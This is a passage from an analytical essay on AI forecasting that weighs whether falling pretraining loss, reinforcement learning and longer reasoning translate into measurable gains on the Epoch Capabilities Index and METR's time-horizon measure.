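A smooth loss curve does not by itself show which abilities a model will have, because loss is an average. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A token the model gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6.

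Suppose that predicting one token in a thousand requires finding the key idea in a mathematical argument. A new model assigns each of those tokens a probability of 50% instead of 1% and predicts everything else as well as before. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by 3.9, but its average loss falls by only 0.004. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average by the same amount without making the model better at mathematics.

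Abilities can also appear abruptly while prediction improves gradually. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90%. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, although the model had only gone from one error in a hundred steps to one in a thousand.

Defenders of premise 2 can point to successful forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also reported predicting how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a standard coding test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

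The coding forecast worked because smaller models already solved some of the problems, which gave OpenAI a curve to extend. Forecasters have no such curve for work that no existing model can do. OpenAI also reported a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster can therefore be confident that a larger run will lower the loss, and fairly confident that it will improve skills that smaller models have begun to show, without knowing how much compute it takes to produce a competent AI researcher.

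### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which he places the start of results on open mathematical problems. In terms of probability, the typical chance that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. (This is a geometric mean, the kind of average that corresponds to averaging logarithms.)

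Pachocki thinks tracking this number is essential for understanding progress in AI. He describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to a predictor. A file takes less space if likely tokens get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter needs two. On OpenAI's figures, the newer model could store the same source code in 23% less space than GPT-3.5.

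The argument linking compression to intelligence is that once a model has learned the easy patterns in text, it can improve only by learning harder ones. A model can learn spelling and the grammar of a programming language early on. After that, it can predict the next line of a program better only if it has learned something about what the program is for, and it can predict the result of a calculation reliably only by doing the calculation. On this view, a developer doesn't have to design each ability separately, since a sufficiently good predictor of varied text must acquire many of them. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure, including for setting limits on how far they push their models.

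That is a good argument that falling loss reflects growing ability of some kind. It doesn't show that a given drop in loss always corresponds to the same gain in ability, and OpenAI's own record suggests otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although it came out nearly three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

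Lower loss is therefore not necessary for greater ability. It is harder to judge whether it is enough. In 2026 the loss fell quickly and models began solving open problems, as expected if Pachocki is right, but OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning over the same period. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki could link mathematical discoveries to a loss of 0.76 only after they had happened, so the chart does not show what a model at 0.70 could do.

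The chart is also hard to translate into effective compute, the quantity used in the argument for short timelines. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, an outsider has to guess the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code. The table shows how much the guess matters, assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, as in the published Chinchilla formula.

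| Assumed floor | Orders of magnitude from 0.99 to 0.76 | Orders of magnitude from 0.76 to 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

If the floor is low, the whole improvement since GPT-3.5 corresponds to a single order of magnitude and the next 0.05 reduction in loss will be easy, but if the floor is 0.70, that reduction will take more than everything since GPT-3.5. Code on a different subject or in a different style would have another floor and probably another exponent. We can't tell from the published losses alone which row is closest to the truth.

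### Whether the choice of text distorts the curve

A model's loss depends on how closely the test resembles its training text, which is why Patel and Han did not use loss to compare models trained on different collections. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem about OpenAI's chart. OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers now train models on more code than they used to. If two models use the same compute, but one trains on text that is 5% code and the other on text that is 30% code, the second will probably predict code better even if it is no more capable overall. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out data.

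The best evidence against Ord's objection comes from models whose parameters are public, because anyone can measure their loss on any text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 such reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He used three mixtures of text (web, code and other material), each drawn from three datasets and newer than anything the models had trained on. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning.

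The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and it hardly mattered which mixture supplied the loss. Models that were better at predicting code were generally better at predicting web pages too. If a heavier diet of code had been distorting the comparison, the code mixture should have ranked the models differently from the others. (Release date still mattered at a fixed loss, so the formula does not support loss as a complete measure of ability either.)

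This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the general downward trend but doesn't fully answer it. Ivanov found weaker agreement between some individual datasets than between the mixtures, and OpenAI's chart depends on one dataset from one codebase. A company's code has its own conventions, so a model that had trained on related code from OpenAI could predict the sample unusually well without having seen it. Ivanov could not test for that because OpenAI's leading models are closed, and he is unsure that his results carry over to them. The simplest remedy would be for OpenAI to publish the same curve for several kinds of text.

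Mowshowitz reports a separate concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Loss is averaged over tokens, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. If a model's losses over a passage add up to 900, the average is 0.90 when the passage is cut into 1,000 tokens but 1.00 when it is cut into 900, even though the model predicted the passage equally well. The new tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens and tends to need fewer of them for the same text, so without a correction, later models would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were.

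That error cannot explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again, because the fall came long after the earlier switch. But it could make the years before 2026 look too flat, and so exaggerate the contrast between the two periods.

### The break in early 2026

The chart drew attention mainly because of this contrast. Cotra, Denain and their colleague at METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models and found a sevenfold speed-up, but that result depends on less than a year of releases after February 2026. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

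A faster fall could mean that OpenAI has found a lasting way to speed up improvements in pretraining. If so, forecasts based on earlier years are too slow. Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to make them.

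*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, that years of delayed work arrived at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and then scale up several times in quick succession. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another large run, which outsiders think usually takes three or four months.

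gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the steep line mixes new progress with a backlog. METR's two rates, 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 after it, imply a total fall of about 0.16 between March 2024 and November 2026. Spread evenly over those 32 months, that comes to about 0.06 a year, well under half the recent rate. Someone who extended the steep line into 2027 would then expect far too much.

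GPT-4.5's loss on the chart supports gw's account. OpenAI released this very large model in February 2025, and its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. Part of the fall after the bend therefore only brought OpenAI's main line of models to a level that the larger GPT-4.5 had already reached.

Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, though a less clear one than in OpenAI's, and thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had stalled and then caught up. But OpenAI's catching up cannot explain any speed-up at Anthropic, so something more general may also have happened. The two companies' loss numbers can't be compared directly because they were measured on different text.

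Both explanations are compatible with the first step of premise 2, that more effective compute lowers the loss. In gw's account, the loss barely moved while OpenAI's pretraining was stalled, then dropped when the company scaled up again. The evidence is less favorable to the second step, that lower loss reliably means a proportionate gain in ability. If that were true, measured ability should have risen faster in early 2026, when the loss fell, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at that time.

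Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason in a research note of 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance in a long chain of reasoning, and that loss does not capture this difference. Both indices allow a model as many output tokens as are useful, so if models get better at using the extra tokens, scores can rise while the loss stays flat, as happened before 2026. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way at first and mainly in prediction later, so that the total rose steadily.

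The explanation fits the record, but so would several others, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. Scoring the same models under a strict limit on output length could test the explanation. If it is right, a break in early 2026 should appear in those scores.

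## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and from letting models write out much longer reasoning before they answer. Neither can lower pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins and without letting the model write out any reasoning.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model solve problems such as multiplication. In a loss measurement, a model that reads "37 × 48 =" has to do the whole calculation in one step to predict the next token. A model that can write first works out 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, then adds them to get 1,776. Each token it writes brings another round of computation, and it can read its earlier results. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason this way more effectively, because attempts that split a problem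 into parts or catch a mistake earn higher scores, and training makes them more common. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan showed how far loss and ability can diverge by comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them, with scores from Epoch AI's public index in the last column.

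| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, meaning that OpenAI trained them to write long reasoning before they answer. o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on AECI with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without long reasoning, has clearly lower loss but gains only 10 points over GPT-4o. A forecaster who ranked the four by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, when it actually comes third. Kaplan's worry is about regulation: a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

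Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three consecutive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) each had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The larger gain came with 3.7, the only one of the three that Epoch AI classes as a reasoning model.

These comparisons can't separate reinforcement learning from inference compute, because the reasoning models had more of both.

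### Open-weight models at a fixed loss

Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models also estimates how much newer models outscore older ones with the same loss. The release-date term in his formula gives a gain of 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. A model released 18 months after another with equal loss should therefore score about 10 points higher.

Over the same era, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The gain at fixed loss was therefore 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result also holds for the leading closed models.

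GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart and differ by 22 points, or about 24 points a year. That is more than three times Ivanov's rate, most likely because this step included the switch from ordinary to reasoning models. All 19 of the models he used were already reasoning models, so his estimate is the better guide to what continues after the switch. His rate is still substantial compared with the period before reasoning models, when the entire frontier rose by about 6 points a year.

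The date term picks up everything that improved over time apart from loss, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better examples for later training and, probably, material copied from stronger closed models. The formula also assumes the same gain every year, so it could not show a contribution that was large in early 2025 and had faded by mid-2026. When Ivanov restricted the sample drastically, for instance to models from a single developer, the estimate moved more, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

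### Ord's exchange rates

Ivanov's rate is per year and doesn't show how much compute the gains required. In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to estimate that amount from charts OpenAI published with o1. The charts plot accuracy on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, against compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the scales are logarithmic and each covers about two orders of magnitude.

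A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute improves accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so going from 20% to 80% with reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute rather than 100 times.

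In percentage points, the second line is slightly more than half as steep, which would imply an increase of about 4,300-fold. But accuracy can't rise above 100%, so odds are a better unit. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about 4, so reaching 16 takes two such steps. Each step is a 100-fold increase, which makes 10,000-fold in total. Ord also checked a later OpenAI chart covering the training of both o1 and o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%, multiplying the odds by 21.

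To bring in pretraining, he used earlier findings by Andy Jones and Epoch AI that 100 times as much training compute is worth about as much as 1,000 times as much inference. A hundredfold increase is also roughly what separated each GPT generation from the next, up to GPT-4. The exchange rates then look like this, with the first two pretraining figures following from the last:

| Inference compute | Reinforcement-learning compute | Pretraining compute |
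|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10× | about 2× |
| 100× | 10,000× | about 20× |
| 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100× |

Reinforcement learning does badly here because it provides so little information per operation. In pretraining, every token of text provides a training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate thousands of tokens, and the only signal is whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But because it does not depend on imitating people, it can train a model to do better than the best human examples.

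The million-fold figure in the last row is very uncertain. In the Hex experiment that Aschenbrenner cited, one order of magnitude of training compute was equivalent to 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference, not 1.5. At that rate, matching a GPT generation would take about 60,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is still forbidding but 16 times smaller than the figure in the table.

A deeper problem is that the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning overlap. In one early comparison, the switch to a reasoning model made it worthwhile to use about 30 times as many tokens, and Ord attributes most of the improvement to those extra tokens. He grants that reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning productive. Without it, the model would have wasted much of the extra reasoning, so crediting the gain to longer reasoning understates what the training achieved.

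### Why the gain might come only once

Even at these rates, developers could at first improve models with little additional compute, because they had been using almost none for reinforcement learning. Suppose that pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same improvement.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
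|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

The first two steps add little to the cost of training, but once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, each further step multiplies nearly the whole cost. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it, and he expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ended. By his estimate, developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, and the next millionfold increase would cost a million times as much.

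This implies a large slowdown. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the total compute budget, unless developers cut back on pretraining. By Ord's rates, fivefold annual growth (0.7 orders of magnitude) improves performance only as much as using 2.2 times as much inference. He also believed that pretraining had stalled, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into ability, and concluded that timelines should lengthen.

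The table assumes that developers get no better at reinforcement learning. If they found a method that needed a tenth of the compute, they could move down a row without using more compute. Ord's slopes come from individual training efforts by one company, so they don't measure how fast such methods improve. The argument for a one-time gain is therefore strong if the method stays fixed, but it is a weak forecast of what researchers will achieve.

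### Progress since October 2025

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index seem to have kept rising faster than they did before reasoning models. If reinforcement learning had brought a one-time gain, they should have jumped and then returned to their old pace. The best score rose 13.7 points in the 13 months from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then another 12.2 points in the eight months to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's linear fits rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for models without reasoning.

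No model had passed Fable 5 in the index's data, which run to mid-August 2026. But the pause lasted only about two months, and a single score can easily be off by three points. Fable 5.2 later scored 9.5 points above Fable 5 on Anthropic's index.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts begun that year, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024 and then Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, adopting the technique brings one lasting increase in speed. The timing leaves some doubt about the cause, because another Epoch AI analysis puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of such models.

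The record is also not a clean test of Ord's argument, because pretraining stalled only temporarily. Mowshowitz dates its recovery at OpenAI to GPT-5.3, released in February 2026, so some of the later progress must have come from better base models.

Steps between models with nearly equal loss make a better test. OpenAI's loss had barely moved by GPT-5.2, yet that model scored 3.3 points above GPT-5 after four months. Anthropic's figures, again from 机器之心, allow a comparison within 2026:

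| Step | Fall in loss | Rise in AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 0.011 | 4.8 |

The loss fell five times as much in the second step, but the gain in ability was almost the same. Something other than lower loss probably produced most of the first gain, which came about a year after Grok 4. Two steps are little evidence, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much reinforcement learning went into each model. If Anthropic was still spending far less on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, it could have scaled it up at little extra cost, which could explain the result. If it was already spending as much on both, it must have found better methods.

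Ord's forecast of slower progress had not come true by late 2026, partly because pretraining recovered. His point about costs may still hold. If it does, training budgets would rise steeply for each further gain, but developers don't publish separate budgets for each stage of training.

### Cost per task

Ord's other concern is that longer reasoning has to be paid for at every use. When failures are easy to spot and the model can try again, the expected cost of a correct answer is

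cost per success = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems using 1,000 tokens per problem and 80% using 100,000, and that tokens cost $10 per million. Each attempt then costs $1 instead of one cent. Accuracy quadruples, but the cost per correct answer rises 25-fold, from five cents to $1.25.

Whether that matters depends on what the alternative costs. If a skilled person would charge $100 for the same answer, a $1 attempt is still very cheap. On these numbers, longer reasoning can add a great deal of ability before people become cheaper, but another hundredfold increase in cost would eliminate the advantage.

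The cost of a given level of performance also falls as models improve. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If a new model needs a third of the tokens and the price per token rises 30%, a task costs 43% of what it did before.

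Prices per token do not all move in the same direction. In November 2026, overfeed.news listed a two-thirds increase in the output price of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and a cut of more than half in the price of another. Token counts and list prices are also only part of the cost of a task. Testing Ord's concern would require comparing the full cost of completing the same tasks, at the same success rate, across successive models.

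The evidence so far suggests that the extra cost of reasoning is temporary for any particular task. A problem is expensive to solve when a model can first do it, and later models solve it with fewer tokens. But the hardest tasks at any moment may stay expensive, because developers can always spend the savings on longer reasoning. For timelines, this means a system could match skilled people on a test well before it could do so for less than they charge.

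### Whether the three kinds of compute make one total

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both happen before release, so their FLOP can be added. The sum is the right number for a budget or legal threshold, but it is a poor guide to ability. By Ord's rates, a FLOP of reinforcement learning can add far more or far less ability than a FLOP of pretraining, depending on how much reinforcement learning the developer has already done.

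His exchange rates do allow a rough effective total. If *P*, *R* and *I* are the factors by which pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute have grown, the equivalent growth in pretraining is

*P* × *R*¹ᐟ³ × *I*²ᐟ³

By this measure, using 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning and 30 times as much inference, with the same pretraining, gives the same improvement as using roughly 200 times as much pretraining. That is a larger increase than the step between two GPT generations.

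The formula helps explain why a chart of pretraining compute missed so much after 2024, but it is a weak basis for forecasts. Its exponents come mostly from mathematics tests. Longer reasoning helps much less with questions about facts the model never learned, and Ord himself notes that accuracy sometimes levels off below 80% however much inference a model gets. The exponent for inference also depends on reinforcement learning, since a model without that training makes poor use of extra tokens. The formula can't be applied to a developer's first use of reinforcement learning, because growth from zero can't be expressed as a multiple.

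The boundary between pretraining and later training can shift. Kaplan warns that a developer facing a cap on pretraining loss could apply intense reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper base model, or continue ordinary next-token training during the later stage.

Inference compute is even harder to include, because the amount depends on how many people use the model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, so 50 billion replies of that length take as much compute as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Making the replies ten times longer adds almost no compute if the model answers a thousand questions, but adds as much as nine more such training runs if it answers 50 billion.

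A single total for effective compute therefore makes sense only if the test and the inference budget per task are specified. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency that hold a benchmark score fixed usually don't specify this budget, so a forecaster who multiplies them by growth in training compute gets a curve that can keep rising even if each answer takes more compute every year. Plotting ability at a fixed inference budget per task would remove that ambiguity.

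## What the trends in measured ability show

Premise 2 requires a measure of ability to compare with compute, and most forecasters use either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon.

### How the two measures are built

The index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a plain average would flatter a model that had taken mostly easy ones. Epoch AI instead assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's ability *m* and the benchmark's difficulty *d*:

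score ÷ (1 − score) = exp[*s*(*m* − *d*)]

Here *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *s* is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A fitting program looks for the values of *m*, *d* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The formula doesn't set the zero point or the size of a unit, so Epoch AI chose them to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 130 and GPT-5 score 150.

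METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The AI attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

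The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)ᵇ

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's results for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8, so GPT-5 should complete about two-thirds of one-hour tasks.

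The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How fast the measures have risen

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since accelerated. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Later fits to recent models give doubling times of 3.5 to 4.5 months, or 6-fold to 11-fold growth a year.

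In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported that, according to METR's November update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

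The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowance for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable testers, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

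Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up more formally by fitting eight kinds of trend line to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. The trend lines included a single straight line, lines with a break, and several upward curves, one of which was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

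Epoch AI judged the lines by how well they predicted later data, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit the past. It fitted each line to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. On those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best.

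Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs from the three measures that sped up because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only a year of earlier WeirdML data in which to look for a break in the trend. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

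Several upward curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The choice matters a great deal for timelines because the pair of lines implies steady progress at the new rate, while a hyperbola implies unlimited ability within a few years. Data from after April 2026 have not settled the question. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimates a further 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's AECI since October 2025.

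Lewis, who objected to premise 2 on the ground that no measure of ability has equal units, also doubts that the agreement among the three measures is strong evidence. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, around the same time as reasoning models. On average these tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and adding them gives more weight in the index to what reasoning models do best. Similarly, METR's suite switches from very short tasks to longer ones, and the share of tasks that models complete begins to rise faster close to that point.

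Lewis's explanation also fits the lack of a break on WeirdML, which is a single test rather than several joined together. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers trained for other things, fits it too. Refitting the trend on one unchanged set of tasks, hard enough to test reasoning models but easy enough to test their predecessors, would help distinguish the two explanations. Until someone does that, the three measures are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

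### The same models on two scales

The objection about units applies even to a perfectly measured trend. The table shows one short series of 50% horizons in two ways. (METR measured the first two models on an earlier set of tasks, which makes a small difference.)

| Model | Released | Horizon in hours | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
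| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 1.3 |

Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is almost three times the size of the one before. It is also larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a sign that hours are not a sensible unit of ability, since few people would say that one model update achieved more than the entire previous history of AI. Measured in doublings, the last two steps are nearly the same size.

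Lewis also finds that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's tasks, and that the logarithm of the horizon closely tracks the ECI. The exponential trend in time horizons and the much straighter trend in the ECI therefore largely reflect the same progress, measured on different scales.

The ECI also has no natural unit. Its formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped formula might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Changing the formula would rarely alter which model ranks higher, but it could make steady progress look like a gradual speed-up or slowdown.

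This undermines claims that AI is getting better "exponentially" in some absolute sense. It matters less for forecasting a particular achievement. Forecasting when AI will complete a certain month-long project requires a scale on which the past trend is regular and the project has a known position, but the scale's units don't have to be equal. The ECI doesn't meet the second requirement, since nobody knows what score a human-level researcher would get. METR's scale does, because it places a month-long project at one month.

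### What an hour means

Hours also have a true zero, and employers already pay for them. Moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is a real change in what an AI can take over, whatever one thinks about units of intelligence. This is the best reply to Lewis, but it works only if an hour of human work means roughly the same thing across the scale.

The measured length of a task depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code, which the engineers already knew. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone experienced on the project. Lewis suggests that human times also explain why the trend is exponential. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with difficulty, then steady gains in the difficulty an AI can handle will produce exponential gains in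 the length of the tasks it can complete.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption held fairly well. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

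That weakens the comparison between progress in the GPT-4 era, when leading models had horizons of a few minutes, and progress since. But the overall trend holds. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, the result nearly matched METR's line. METR's chart seems to be a good record of growing ability on its software tasks, even if its hours don't all represent the same amount of ability.

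The tasks themselves are a larger limitation. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a clear goal that a program can check. Most jobs, by contrast, involve other people, background knowledge and results that take judgement to assess. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

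METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But on tasks that required understanding video, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The gap may be large even within AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times Google's.

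### Reliability and the constant failure rate

An AI that succeeds half the time is useful when failures are cheap and easy to spot. Much paid work needs a higher success rate. Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task an AI can do at any level of reliability. He assumed that the AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. The chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of length *h*, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

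chance of success = 2⁻ᵗᐟʰ

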